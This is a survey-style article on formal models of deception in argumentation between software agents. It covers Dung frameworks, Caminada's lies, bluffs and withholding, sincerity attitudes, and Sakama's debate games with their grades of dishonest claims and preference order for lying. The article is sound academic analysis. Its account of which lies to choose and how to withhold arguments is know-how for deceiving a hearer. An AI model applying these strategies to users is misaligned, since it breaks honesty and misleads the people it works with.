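# Deception in Formal Models of Argument Between Agents

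## Formal argumentation and the assumption that speakers are sincere

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence and logic that studies which conclusions an agent can reasonably draw from conflicting reasons. It represents a dispute as a network of arguments, with an arrow from one argument to another if the first attacks the second. A mathematical rule then determines which arguments a rational agent may accept. Researchers use these networks to model how one agent sorts out its own inconsistent information, and to model dialogues in which two or more agents each put forward some of the arguments they know. The agents are software in most of the literature, although most of the examples involve people.

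In a dialogue, the network contains only what the agents choose to say. An agent with a stake in the result can therefore tamper with the network by inventing an argument, withholding one, or misstating which argument attacks which. Most formal models of dialogue rule this out by assuming that agents are sincere, meaning that they put forward only arguments they accept themselves. A smaller group of models drops this assumption to study deception, which includes lying, bluffing, withholding arguments and announcing false attacks in order to mislead. Researchers in this group disagree about where exactly the deception lies, whether a hearer can detect it and whether it benefits the deceiver, but they all start from the formal methods of the sincere models.

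### Arguments, attacks and acceptance

Most of the machinery of formal argumentation goes back to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments together with a relation saying which argument attacks which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on what the argument consists of.

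The central idea is defence. A set of arguments defends an argument A if, for every attacker of A, the set contains an argument that attacks that attacker. A set is admissible if it defends all its members and no member attacks itself or another member. An admissible set is a position that someone could hold against every objection in the framework.

A semantics is a rule that determines which arguments in a framework an agent can accept together. Two semantics matter here. Preferred semantics, the bolder one, returns every admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set. There is always at least one such set, and there may be several. Grounded semantics is the most cautious rule and always returns exactly one set, which can be empty. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded set is the smallest S for which F(S) = S. In a finite framework, one finds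 it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first round brings in the arguments that nothing attacks, the second adds the arguments that those defend, and so on until a round adds nothing.

In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One says that the other's government does not recognise his own. The other replies that the non-recognition is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded set is empty. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing attacks this new argument, so it joins the grounded set in the first round of the calculation, and the speaker's original argument, which it defends, joins in the second. Dung sums up the principle with an old saying: "The one who has the last word laughs best".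 The result is the same whether or not the terrorism charge is true, and whether or not the speaker believes it.

An equivalent description gives each argument one of three labels. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, a workshop paper of 2009, states the rules:

- An argument is *in* (accepted) only if all its attackers are out.
- It is *out* (rejected) only if at least one attacker is in.
- It is *undecided* (left open) only if no attacker is in and at least one attacker is not out.

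Some frameworks allow several labellings that obey these rules. The grounded set corresponds to the one with the fewest arguments in.

### A used car, presented five ways

A seller tells a buyer, "Buy this car, it is reliable" (argument a). The car was once in a crash (b), which is a reason to doubt its reliability, so b attacks a. The seller controls what the buyer learns. The buyer applies the semantics to the framework as the buyer knows it, and buys the car if a is accepted.

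| What the seller does | What the buyer sees | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the crash | b attacks a | {b} | {b} |
| Withholds the crash | a alone | {a} | {a} |
| Discloses the crash and adds, falsely, "a garage repaired the damage" (c) | c attacks b, b attacks a | {a, c} | {a, c} |
| Mentions the crash but conceals that it counts against a | a and b, no attack | {a, b} | {a, b} |
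| Discloses the crash and claims, falsely, that a attacks b | a and b attack each other | empty | {a} and {b} |

Argument b attacks a, and nothing attacks b. If the seller discloses every argument, b is in, a is out, and the buyer does not buy. If the seller withholds b, the buyer knows of no argument that attacks a, and so accepts a.

The false claim of a repair takes effect in two rounds. Nothing attacks c, so c is in; c attacks b, so b is out. With its only attacker out, a is in again, and the buyer buys the car despite knowing about the crash. An honest seller would produce the same framework for the buyer if a garage really had repaired the car, so the graph alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

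A seller can conceal an attack even while telling the buyer about the crash. Suppose the seller mentions in passing that the car once had a knock, in a tone that suggests a scratched bumper. The buyer then holds both a and b and sees no conflict between them. This deception fails if the buyer sees every attack among the arguments it is aware of, an assumption called attack-omniscience.

In the last row, the seller announces a spurious attack, one the seller does not believe holds. The seller insists that a car that runs this well cannot have been in a serious crash, so a and b now attack each other. This is the same structure as the Nixon diamond, a stock example in Dung's paper in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican. Grounded semantics leaves both arguments undecided, while preferred semantics allows either to be accepted. The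 spurious attack achieves less than the other three deceptions because it only moves a from out to undecided, which might persuade a bold buyer but not a cautious one.

The four dishonest rows cover the basic ways to falsify a framework. A framework consists of arguments and attacks, and a speaker can add or omit either one. More elaborate schemes combine these four operations. The only other way to deceive is to misreport the result of the calculation. For example, a seller could falsely tell a buyer who does not work out the labels independently that argument a stands. In all these cases, the seller wants the buyer to accept a conclusion that full disclosure would defeat, which is the main motive for deception throughout this literature.

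### Lies, bluffs and withholding

The table sorts deceptions by what they do to the buyer's framework, while Caminada sorts dishonesty by the speaker's relation to what they say. He distinguishes three classes and first states two of them in the logic of knowledge. An agent lies about p if it utters p and knows that p is false. It bluffs if it utters p and knows neither that p is true nor that p is false. Caminada calls this "bullshit", a term he takes from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005). A liar wants the hearer to believe p, whereas a bluffer often just wants to look knowledgeable and might have been equally happy to assert the opposite.

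The remaining class needs no false or unfounded statement. Caminada calls it "deception", in a much narrower sense than the general one, but "withholding" is a clearer name. In his example, someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend tells him, truthfully, that the newspaper predicts good weather. The speaker knows that this newspaper's forecasts are notoriously bad and that the far more reliable television news predicts rain, but mentions neither, so the friend ends up with the wrong forecast.

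Withholding can mislead in this way only if the hearer's reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn earlier conclusions. In classical logic, new premises never overturn conclusions, so a hearer who lacks a premise will miss some conclusions but will not draw any that the premise would have cancelled. A hearer who reasons by default and learns that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, wrongly concludes that Tweety can fly. Caminada describes this as the difference between missing inferences and wrong inferences. Argumentation frameworks are non-monotonic. In the first two rows of the car table, for example, a is accepted once b is removed.

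Caminada applies the classes to argumentation by replacing knowledge of the truth with having a position that one can defend against criticism. *Truth, Lies and BS*, a two-page version of the paper, gives the most compact definitions. A lie is a statement that conflicts with the speaker's own framework, such as declaring an argument justified when the framework makes it unjustified. Withholding means sharing only selected arguments, so that an argument's status changes for the hearer to one the speaker does not believe it has.

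On these definitions, whether the repair claim c is a lie depends on the seller's framework, not the buyer's. Suppose the seller knows that the chassis is still bent (argument d). Then d attacks c, c attacks b and b attacks a, so the grounded calculation adds d in the first round and b in the second. Both c and a are out for the seller, which makes c a lie. If the seller has no idea whether anyone repaired the car, c is a bluff. If the seller has a garage invoice and no reason to doubt it, c is sincere. The lie also requires the seller to be dishonest in a second way, by keeping quiet about d, because once the buyer learns of d, c is defeated and the crash counts against the car again.

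Caminada treats bluffing in argumentation as a matter of degree, measured by how few of the relevant arguments the speaker has. In his example, a bank called Hortis is near bankruptcy because of its mortgage securities (A). The finance minister has promised to save it (B, which attacks A), but even the state does not have enough money (C, which attacks B). Bob knows all three arguments and Alex knows only A. Both conclude that the bank is in trouble, and the full framework supports that conclusion. Yet Caminada counts Alex's claim as more of a bluff than Bob's, because Alex could not defend it if someone brought up the minister's promise.

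This describes something true of pundits, but it is a poor test of honesty. Alex asserts only what his own framework supports, so he is sincere but knows little. It seems better to call him ill-informed and to keep "bluff" for a claim that the speaker has no grounds to accept or reject, as in Caminada's first definition.

The second row of the car table can involve lying as well as withholding. If the seller says "buy this car, it is reliable" and withholds the crash, the seller is endorsing an argument that is out in the seller's own framework, which is a lie by Caminada's definition. It would be withholding alone if the buyer already believed argument a from reading a consumer guide and the seller said nothing.

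### What a sincere agent may assert and accept

A good deal of work rests on the assumption of sincerity, which may look naive, and much of that work is about exactly what sincerity should require. In *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002), each agent has a private knowledge base, a possibly inconsistent set of formulas ranked by how firmly the agent believes them. An argument is a conclusion together with a minimal consistent set of premises that entails it, and it is only as strong as its weakest premise. One argument undercuts another by concluding that one of its premises is false, unless the target is strictly stronger. The acceptable arguments are then computed in a way similar to Dung's grounded semantics.

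Each agent has a public commitment store that records what it says. Agents reason from their own knowledge bases and each other's commitments. Each agent also has two attitudes, one governing what it may say and the other what it may accept. The 2002 paper defined five such attitudes, and *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003) added a sixth, the "careful" speaker.

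| Test for a proposition p | Speaker who may assert p if it passes | Hearer who may accept p if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has an argument for p | confident | credulous |
| The agent has an argument for p and no stronger argument for not-p | careful | cautious |
| The agent has an acceptable argument for p | thoughtful | sceptical |

A car sale shows how confident, careful and thoughtful agents differ. Suppose a seller believes that a car is reliable, that one should buy a reliable car, that this car was in a crash, and that a crashed car is not reliable. The seller holds the last two beliefs more firmly than the first. A confident seller may say "buy this car" because there is an argument for it. More surprisingly, a careful seller may say it too. A careful agent checks only for an argument for the opposite conclusion, "do not buy this car", and the seller has none, even though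 the crash defeats the premise that the car is reliable. A thoughtful seller cannot say it, because the crash undercuts the argument and nothing restores it.

Parsons and colleagues prove that careful and thoughtful speakers may each assert things that the other may not, so the tests in the table do not get steadily stricter. A thoughtful agent, for instance, can assert p despite holding a stronger argument for not-p, as long as a third argument defeats the stronger one. The paper also shows that a more demanding hearer, the "querulous" agent, which insists on acceptable arguments for every premise and for every premise of those arguments, accepts exactly the same propositions as a sceptical one.

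Strictly speaking, only the thoughtful agent is a sincere speaker. A confident agent can assert something that it would reject if it checked, so it can unknowingly tell what Caminada would class as a lie. Parsons and colleagues defend the confident attitude as a sensible response to limited resources, since the agent can assert what looks reasonable and examine it properly if somebody objects.

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2003) report in *On the Outcomes of Formal Inter-agent Dialogues* that when both agents have thoughtful and sceptical attitudes, neither can deliberately mislead the other by getting a proposition accepted while holding a better argument for its negation. This kind of sincerity does not guarantee everything one might want from a dialogue.

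It does not ensure that the agents reach the conclusion their joint information supports. The same paper gives a counterexample, which can be recast with the car. The seller knows that the car came from a certain depot, and also has a weaker reason to think it reliable, namely that it passed an inspection. The buyer knows that cars from that depot are unreliable, but not that this car is one of them. The seller says that the car is reliable, the buyer finds no objection, and they agree without either of them mentioning the depot. If they had pooled their information, they would have rejected the claim. Yet both agents are thoughtful and sceptical, and neither hid anything on purpose.

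The order in which a speaker presents its arguments can also change the outcome. Parsons and colleagues construct a case in which a speaker has two arguments for one conclusion. The hearer accepts the conclusion if the speaker opens with the first argument. If the speaker opens with the second, it loses, even if it presents the first afterwards, because the hearer can use a premise of the second argument to attack both. This can happen whatever attitudes the agents have.

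Parsons and colleagues describe two ways to take these results. If we want agents with rhetorical skill, it is good that clever play can change the outcome. But if we think of a dialogue as something like an auction, the outcome should depend on what the participants know, not on the order in which they speak. By their test, the order of assertions makes no difference if and only if the agents end up accepting exactly what is acceptable given their combined knowledge bases. To pass this test, the agents must assert every proposition that bears on the topic, but Parsons and colleagues report finding no systematic way to identify those propositions. Instead, they have the agents assert every argument and every implication that might be relevant, and do not require them to take turns.

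### Inquiry that matches the pooled evidence

Black and Hunter (2009), in *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, built a system that reaches the pooled outcome. It covers inquiry dialogues, in which two agents cooperate to settle a question that neither can settle alone. Earlier protocols could fail to reach that outcome even with willing participants. In one example from Parsons and colleagues, one agent knows that q implies p and that r implies p, and the other knows r. Together they can prove p, but if the first agent opens with "q implies p", the protocol prevents them from finding the proof.

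Black and Hunter designed their system with medicine in mind, where relevant knowledge is spread among different people and a wrong answer can do serious harm. Each belief in the system has a number indicating its reliability, so an established clinical guideline could outrank a small trial. The agents conduct two kinds of dialogue. In one, called *argument inquiry*, they try to build an argument that neither could build alone. An agent that knows a rule such as "if x and y, then z" opens the dialogue with that rule. The literals x, y and z go onto a list, and both agents try to supply arguments for them, opening nested dialogues when necessary.

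In a *warrant inquiry* the agents test whether an argument is undefeated. They build a tree with that argument at the root and each argument's defeaters as its children. Then they mark the tree from the bottom up. An argument is defeated if it has at least one undefeated child, and undefeated otherwise. In the car example, if the tree has a at the root, b below it and nothing below b, then b is undefeated and a is defeated. If both agents believe that a garage repaired the damage, they add c below b, and a is undefeated. In these examples the marks match the labels in and out, but the tree method has extra rules against circular argument and does not agree with Dung's semantics in general.

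The only moves are opening a dialogue, asserting an argument, and closing. A dialogue ends when both agents close one after the other, so an agent that still has something to contribute can keep it going. Black and Hunter also supply a strategy that selects exactly one legal move at every point. The agents therefore cannot choose which argument to lead with, or engage in the tactical play that caused problems in the earlier protocols.

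Black and Hunter compare their dialogues with a single imaginary agent that holds the beliefs of both participants. They show that the dialogues are sound and complete relative to this benchmark, which means roughly that the two agents reach all and only the conclusions that the imaginary agent would reach. Merging the two sets of beliefs would give the same conclusions, but medical information is often private, and transmitting large belief bases takes substantial resources. In a dialogue, the agents share only what could bear on the question.

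The assumption of sincerity is easiest to defend when agents share a goal. In a hospital where both agents want the right treatment for the patient, neither gains by misleading the other, so the assumption does no harm. The outcome then depends only on the agents' pooled beliefs, so one can know it in advance, and no further argument from either agent could overturn it. Deception is also hard to study without this pooled outcome as a benchmark. Someone who says the seller's silence misled the buyer is comparing what the buyer concluded with what the buyer would have concluded from full disclosure, and the pooled outcome is the natural way to make that comparison precise.

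The guarantee does not extend to truth. If both doctors believe the same outdated guideline, their dialogue will faithfully reproduce its mistake.

### What the guarantee needs

Four assumptions stand behind the match between the dialogue and the pooled beliefs:

1. *Sincere assertion.* Agents assert only arguments that they can build from beliefs they hold or have heard from the other side, and do not endorse a conclusion that they reject.
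2. *Disclosure.* Agents bring up everything they know that could change the outcome.
3. *Shared attacks.* Both agents see the same attacks among the arguments that are on the table.
4. *Trusted sources.* Agents take what they hear into their own reasoning at face value.

The first assumption is slightly weaker than the usual definition of a sincere speaker because full disclosure requires an agent in an inquiry to mention arguments that its own framework defeats, along with the arguments that defeat them. For example, an honest seller can say "it is a reliable model, but this one was in a crash".

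The attitudes of Parsons and colleagues cannot enforce the first assumption. Whether a seller has an acceptable argument depends on the seller's private knowledge base, which the buyer cannot inspect. A sceptical buyer has some protection, but only against claims that conflict with what the buyer already knows. If the buyer knows about the crash and hears about the repair for the first time, c has no attacker, and the sceptical buyer accepts it just as the credulous one does.

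A seller who withholds the crash violates disclosure. If the seller also recommends the car, this violates sincere assertion too. If the buyer instead brings argument a from a consumer guide, the seller violates only disclosure. The false repair claim violates sincere assertion whether it is a lie or a bluff. If the seller knows that the chassis is still bent, the lie also violates disclosure.

Concealing the attack of b on a breaks the assumption of shared attacks, and so does adding a spurious attack of a on b. How a speaker could do either depends on how much structure the arguments have. In Dung's frameworks an attack is just an arrow between arguments, so a speaker can announce or suppress it separately from them. In the systems of Parsons and colleagues and of Black and Hunter, agents work out the attacks from the content of the arguments and the ranking of beliefs. A seller who wanted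 to conceal an attack would have to withhold a belief, in this case the rule that a crashed car is unreliable. A seller who wanted to add one would have to overstate a ranking, say by presenting the car's reliability as no less certain than the crash. The two claims would then block each other, as in the Nixon diamond. Parsons, McBurney and Wooldridge, in *The mechanics of some formal inter-agent dialogues*, rule out overstated rankings by stipulating that both players agree on the degrees of belief.

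The assumption that sources are trusted is about the hearer. In *Arguing about Trust in Information Sources*, Amgoud and Demolombe (2014) criticize existing dialogue models for treating all agents as trustworthy, so that an agent accepts any information that does not contradict its own beliefs. They distinguish six kinds of trust, including trust in *sincerity* and trust in *competence*. A car buyer who trusts the seller's sincerity about a claim believes that if the seller makes the claim, the seller believes it. A buyer who trusts the seller's competence believes that if the seller believes the claim, it is true. The buyer is entitled to accept the claim only with both kinds of trust. A lie exploits trust in sincerity, while a bluff exploits both kinds, because the buyer assumes the seller has an informed opinion when the seller has none.

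The other two kinds of trust concern silence. If the buyer trusts the seller's *cooperativity* about crashes, the buyer believes that a seller who knew of a crash would mention it. Trust in *completeness* is stronger, because the buyer then believes that if there had been a crash, the seller would have said so. Amgoud and Demolombe show that when the seller says nothing, a buyer who trusts cooperativity concludes that the seller does not believe there was a crash, and a buyer who trusts completeness concludes that there was none. In their example, a building's residents assume that the lift works because the caretaker has not warned them. For a buyer with this kind of trust, withholding b leaves a gap in the framework and also gives the buyer a reason to believe that b is false.

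In their system, trust on any given point is all or nothing, whereas other models give it degrees. Agents can also argue about whether that trust is justified. Proof that the seller once said something the seller did not believe, even on an unrelated subject, attacks every argument that relies on the seller's sincerity. To attack the seller's cooperativity in the same way, the buyer must show that the seller believed something and failed to mention it, so a buyer who has never heard of the crash cannot use it to make that case.

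## Dishonest claims as moves to win a debate

Black and Hunter's agents cooperate to find an answer, but in a debate each side wants to win. Chiaki Sakama, a computer scientist at Wakayama University, models debates as a game in which players may make claims they do not believe. On his view, a claim is dishonest if the player's own knowledge does not support it, even if the claim is true or the opponent does not believe it.

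*Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2012) defines a debate game for Dung's abstract frameworks. Each of the two players has a private framework and adds the opponent's arguments to it as the debate goes on. One player makes an opening claim, and the two then take turns refuting each other until one has no reply and loses.

An abstract framework does not show how a speaker builds an argument, so it cannot show what a dishonest speaker leaves out. Sakama's *Debate Games in Logic Programming* (2013) rebuilds the game with players whose knowledge consists of explicit rules. The first version appeared in the proceedings *Kiel Declarative Programming Days 2013* (edited by Hanus and Rocha, 2013), and the second, with somewhat different rules, appeared in their follow-up volume, *Declarative Programming and Knowledge Management* (2014).

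### The rules of the game

Each player's knowledge is a logic program, a list of rules of the form "conclusion ← conditions". A rule without conditions is a fact. Rules can contain two kinds of negation. *¬credible* means that the witness is not credible, while *not ¬credible* means only that nothing shows that the witness is not credible. Conditions of the second kind are default assumptions, which a player makes until someone proves the contrary.

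A player's beliefs depend on the program's answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions the player could hold. To check whether a set S is an answer set, we delete every rule that assumes *not q* for some q in S, remove the *not* assumptions from the remaining rules, and work out what follows. If the result is exactly S, then S is an answer set. A program can have several answer sets, and a player firmly believes only what is in all of them.

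An argument is a chain of rules in which every condition, apart from the assumptions, is the conclusion of a later rule. It must not contain unnecessary rules or attack itself. One argument *undercuts* another if it proves something that the other assumes to be unproven, and *rebuts* it if the two have contradictory conclusions. An undercutting argument always defeats its target. A rebutting argument defeats its target unless the target undercuts it, so two arguments that only rebut each other defeat each other.

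The opening claim is an argument from the first player's own program. Every later claim names one of the opponent's earlier arguments, not necessarily the latest, and gives an argument that defeats it. Players can also use rules they have heard from the opponent, which they store separately from their own. In the 2013 version, a player who cannot defeat an argument it hears must delete any of its own rules whose assumptions that argument contradicts.

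A player cannot make the same claim twice, so every debate ends, because there are only finitely many arguments to make. Each player must also be consistent, meaning that the arguments it builds entirely from its original program must not attack one another. The 2014 version keeps this requirement but allows repetition and no longer makes players delete rules. Two players can then go on forever, one claiming p because nothing proves q and the other claiming q because nothing proves p, and nobody wins.

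### The broken light

Sakama illustrates the game with a trial. The two sides start with these programs:

| Prosecutor | Defence |
|---|---|
| guilty ← suspect, motive | ¬guilty ← suspect, not evidence |
| evidence ← witness, not ¬credible | ¬credible ← witness, dark |
| Facts: suspect, motive, witness | Facts: suspect, dark |

The prosecutor claims that the suspect is guilty because he had a motive. The defence rebuts this by arguing that he is not guilty because there is no evidence. The prosecutor answers that there is evidence, since a witness saw the suspect on the night of the crime. This undercuts the defence's argument, which assumed there was none.

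The prosecutor's new argument also assumes that nothing discredits the witness. The defence undercuts it by claiming that the testimony is not credible because it was dark. The defence can build this argument only because the prosecutor has just supplied the fact that there was a witness, which was not in the defence's own program. The prosecutor cannot defeat the argument about the darkness, so he deletes his rule about evidence, and the defence wins a debate in which every claim so far has been honest.

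On a strict reading, the 2013 rules let the prosecutor win honestly, a possibility Sakama does not discuss. The arguments about motive and lack of evidence rebut each other, so the prosecutor can answer the defence's first reply by presenting the motive again. This does not count as repeating a claim, because his opening claim had no target. The defence could then answer only by repeating its first reply word for word, which the rules forbid, so the prosecutor would win. This looks like an unintended result of how the ban on repetition is worded.

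Sakama then adds three things to the prosecutor's knowledge: there was a light at the victim's apartment, the light was broken, and it was not dark if there was a light and nothing shows that the light was broken. When the defence claims that it was dark, the prosecutor now replies that it was not, because the witness saw the suspect under the light. He does not mention that the light was broken.

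The prosecutor takes both the rule about the light and the fact that there was one from his own program, so he has invented neither. His argument is dishonest because it relies on an assumption he knows to be wrong. The defence cannot undercut him because it does not know about the broken light, although it can still insist that it was dark. Sakama does not follow the game any further.

The dishonest argument also lets the prosecutor keep his other beliefs. He no longer has to delete his rule about evidence, because he can now defeat the argument that contradicted it. The revision procedure checks only whether he can construct a defeating argument, not whether he believes it.

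### Five grades of claim

Sakama sorts claims by comparing their conclusions with the speaker's answer sets. In each of his examples, the speaker claims the first rule of the program shown.

| Grade | Where the conclusions stand | Example program | Its answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | In every answer set, and the rules in the argument do yield them | p ← not q | {p} |
| Misleading | In every answer set, but the rules in the argument do not yield them | p ← not q; p ← q; q | {p, q} |
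| Incredible | In some answer sets but not all | p ← not q; q ← not p | {p} and {q} |
| Incorrect | In no answer set, but consistent with at least one | p ← not q; q | {q} |
| False | Inconsistent with every answer set | p ← not ¬p; ¬p | {¬p} |

A credible claim is honest, and the other four kinds are dishonest. A misleading claim gives the wrong reason for something the speaker believes. For example, a used-car seller might say that a car is reliable because it still has its original engine, when the seller knows that it is reliable because a garage fitted a new one. An incredible claim presents one of two open possibilities as settled, such as saying that a noise comes from the exhaust when the seller cannot tell whether it comes from the exhaust or the gearbox. The seller makes an incorrect claim by saying that a car is reliable because it has never crashed, if the seller knows of a crash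 and has no other evidence about its reliability. A seller who makes a false claim believes the opposite of its conclusion.

The full definitions also account for the rules the player has heard from the opponent. One may add any selection of these rules to the player's own program, including none, as long as the selection is consistent with the program. A claim is credible if it passes the test for at least one selection, but an incredible or false claim must meet the relevant condition for every selection. An incorrect claim's conclusions must be missing from the answer sets for every selection, but they need to be consistent with an answer set for only one selection.

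The 2014 version has a lenient standard of honesty. A player who claims p because nothing proves q, and then hears an unanswerable proof of q, can repeat the claim and still count as honest by selecting none of the opponent's rules. The 2013 version prevents this by requiring the player to delete the rule.

The prosecutor's claim that it was not dark is incorrect. He knows that the light was broken, so his rule about the light never applies, and "not dark" is in none of his answer sets, whatever he selects from the defence's rules. The claim is not false, because nothing in his own program shows that it was dark. It would be false if he also had a rule saying that the scene is dark when the light is broken.

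Caminada's classes divide up the same claim differently. The prosecutor lies by endorsing an argument that his own knowledge defeats. The bare statement that it was not dark is closer to a bluff, because he has no grounds to accept or reject it apart from what the defence has told him. He also withholds the fact about the light, which the defence needs to undercut his argument. Sakama's grade measures only how far the conclusion is from the prosecutor's beliefs.

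### No dishonesty without assumptions

Sakama shows that if neither player's program contains a default assumption, every claim in the debate is credible. Without assumptions, the rules behave like classical logic, and a consistent program has exactly one answer set, which contains everything that follows from its rules. A player therefore believes the conclusions of any argument they build from those rules. The prosecutor could mislead by leaving out the broken light only because his rule about the light had an exception.

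The result needs one more condition, because players can build arguments from their opponents' rules. Suppose a buyer argues that a car has been in a crash and that crashed cars are unreliable. The seller knows that the car has never crashed, but believes that crashed cars are reliable because garages overhaul them. The seller can combine the buyer's fact with this rule and argue that the car has been in a crash and is therefore reliable. Neither player has used a default assumption, yet the seller has asserted a crash while knowing it did not happen, which is a false claim by Sakama's definition. Sakama's proof takes for granted that borrowed rules are consistent with the borrower's beliefs. The proof works if this is added as a condition.

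In the game, agents who reason without defaults can make only credible claims, but this does not show that they cannot lie. The game models dishonesty by omission but not fabrication. Every argument must consist of rules that the player already has or has heard from the opponent, so a seller with no information about a repair cannot say "a garage repaired the damage", although real sellers can.

Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* (2011) models fabrication using abduction, which is reasoning from something one wants to explain to hypotheses that would explain it. A dishonest speaker can reason the same way from a conclusion it wants others to accept. The paper gives agents logic programs with disinformation and distinguishes two aims. In *deductive dishonesty*, the speaker leads another agent to a wrong conclusion. In *abductive dishonesty*, the speaker prevents another agent from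 finding the right explanation, as a burglar might by making a break-in look like an accident. An agent can pursue either aim by lying, bluffing or withholding information.

*Abduction in Argumentation Frameworks and its Use in Debate Games* (Sakama, 2013) applies abduction to debates. A player whose argument is not justified looks for conditions under which it would be, and can use them to find a counter-claim or to build a dishonest one. The logic-programming paper suggests a similar extension in which players could include hypotheses whose truth they do not know, which would allow bluffs about matters of fact.

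### When honesty is enough to win

In general, one cannot predict who will win a debate game. However, Sakama proves that an honest player wins if they know every rule that the opponent knows and at least one more.

The proof relies on the fact that every rule the opponent can use is already in the better-informed player's program. Suppose the better-informed player makes a credible claim and the opponent defeats it with a counterargument. If nothing in the program defeated the counterargument, its conclusions would be in every answer set, and the original claim could not have been credible. The better-informed player therefore always has a reply. Debates in the 2013 version are finite, so the opponent eventually runs out of arguments.

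The better-informed player can still lose by being dishonest. In Sakama's example, one player knows q and the rule "p ← not q", while the other knows only q. The first player claims p, the second replies with q, and the first has no answer. Similarly, a seller who says a car is reliable because it has never crashed loses to a buyer who knows about the crash, even if the buyer knows nothing else about the car.

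The proof has a gap because it treats a player with no *honest* reply as having no reply at all. Suppose a defence lawyer knows that the suspect was either at work or at home on the night of the crime, but not which. The lawyer claims that the suspect is innocent because nothing shows that he was at the scene. The prosecutor answers that he was at the scene because nothing shows that he was at work or at home. The lawyer also knows the prosecutor's rule, and knows that it does not apply. But the system has no argument with the conclusion "at work or at home", so the lawyer has to say either "he was at work" or "he was at home". Each of these is in only one of the lawyer's two answer sets, so both replies are incredible, and Sakama counts them as dishonest.

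This case suggests that the grade "incredible" covers some fairly innocent behaviour. The lawyer is right to reject the prosecutor's argument and overstates only one detail. The result still seems to hold for programs with a single answer set, where nothing can be incredible.

A more serious limitation is that one player rarely knows everything the other knows. In the trial, the prosecutor knows about the motive and the defence knows that it was dark, so the result does not help the prosecutor, who has no honest argument left to make about the darkness. If one player does know everything, that player's program is the same as the pooled information of both, so the result shows that honesty wins when one side already has the answer an inquiry would reach.

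### Which dishonest claim to make first

Sakama thinks players have a reason to be dishonest when they cannot refute the opponent honestly and would lose by staying silent. A player who still has an honest refutation does not need to take the risk. Dishonesty also limits what players can say later, because they must not contradict themselves. For example, a player who knows q but claims "p because nothing proves q" cannot bring up q later, even if q would win the debate.

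This reasoning covers only the next move, however. An honest reply can give the opponent something to use, as the prosecutor's mention of the witness did. A player who foresaw this might prefer a dishonest claim even when an honest one is available.

Sakama argues that the further a claim is from what a player believes, the more likely it is to clash with something else the player wants to say. Sakama therefore ranks credible claims first in order of preference, then incredible, then incorrect, and false claims last. A player who makes an incredible claim at least considers its conclusion possible. The conclusion of an incorrect claim has no support in the player's beliefs but does not contradict them, while the conclusion of a false claim contradicts them.

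He leaves misleading claims out of the order because he considers them useless. He argues that if a conclusion is in every answer set, some argument must yield it honestly, so the player could make a credible claim with the same conclusions. His own example is an exception. The program contains "p ← not q", "p ← q" and the fact q, and the only credible argument for p uses q. Its conclusions are p and q, so the honest version reveals q, which the misleading version conceals. The seller who credits the original engine may do so to keep the buyer from asking why the car needed a new one.

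The order is a rule of thumb, and Sakama does not prove that it is the best strategy. In his smallest examples, all three grades restrict the player equally. A player who makes the incredible or the incorrect claim can no longer use q, and one who makes the false claim can no longer use ¬p. The harm depends on how much the player will need the argument that the claim rules out. A false claim about a side issue may do no harm, while an incorrect claim can block the player's best argument.

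The order also leaves out the risk of being caught, which depends on what the opponent knows. Suppose a seller can answer a buyer's doubts by saying either that the car is reliable because it has never crashed, which is incorrect, or that the mileage on the clock is accurate, which is false because the seller wound it back. The buyer has found the crash in a public register but has no way to check the mileage. Sakama's order still recommends the claim about the crash, which the buyer can refute at once, over the claim about the mileage.

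A player in the game has no model of what the opponent knows, so cannot make this comparison. The game also has no penalty for a player whose lie is discovered. The order of preference depends only on the speaker's own beliefs, although Sakama also considers how a player can detect dishonest arguments, and his later work on manipulation considers what a speaker wants the hearer to believe. If one proven lie can discredit a seller's other claims, as in Amgoud and Demolombe's system, the seller would do better to choose the lie that the buyer is least able to disprove, even if it is furthest from what the seller believes.

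## Hearers who suspect withheld arguments

A player in Sakama's game can refute an opponent's argument but cannot accuse the opponent of knowing that it is wrong. To make that accusation, a hearer needs some idea of what the speaker knows. *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* (Takahashi and Yokohama, 2016) therefore gives the hearer a model of the speaker's knowledge. In its dialogues, a hearer can voice a suspicion and the speaker can try to explain it away.

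In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to join Professor Charlie's research laboratory. She knows that Charlie is both generous and strict, and that Bob wants a professor who is generous but not strict. She tells Bob they should apply because Charlie is generous, and does not mention that he is strict.

If Bob has never heard that Charlie is strict, he accepts the argument. If he has heard it but doesn't know whether Alice has, he can object that Charlie is strict, as he would to someone who had made an honest mistake. He can accuse her of hiding it only if he knows that she knows it and that she knows he dislikes strict professors.

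### Opponent models as a tool for speakers

An opponent model represents what one agent believes about the arguments and attacks another agent knows. Researchers had already used such models to help speakers choose what to say. Rienstra, Thimm and Oren (2013), in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation*, use recursive models, in which an agent can also represent what its opponent believes about the agent's own knowledge. They add probabilities for cases where the agent is unsure what the opponent knows, and "virtual arguments", which the agent does not know but presumes to exist, as a rough way to represent risk. In their tests, agents with these additions performed better in dialogues.

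Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues (2013) propose in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* that an agent can also build its model of an opponent from past dialogues. Suppose someone recommends a restaurant because a chef praised it in the newspaper, then defends the chef's opinion by saying that he won a national award. A later opponent who cites the same newspaper piece may well know about the award too. The agent estimates how likely this is by calculating what share of the past opponents who used the first argument followed it with the second. Arguments that the current opponent has used enter the model with full confidence, because Hadjinikolis and colleagues assume that agents believe what they say. A liar could therefore fill the model with arguments it does not believe.

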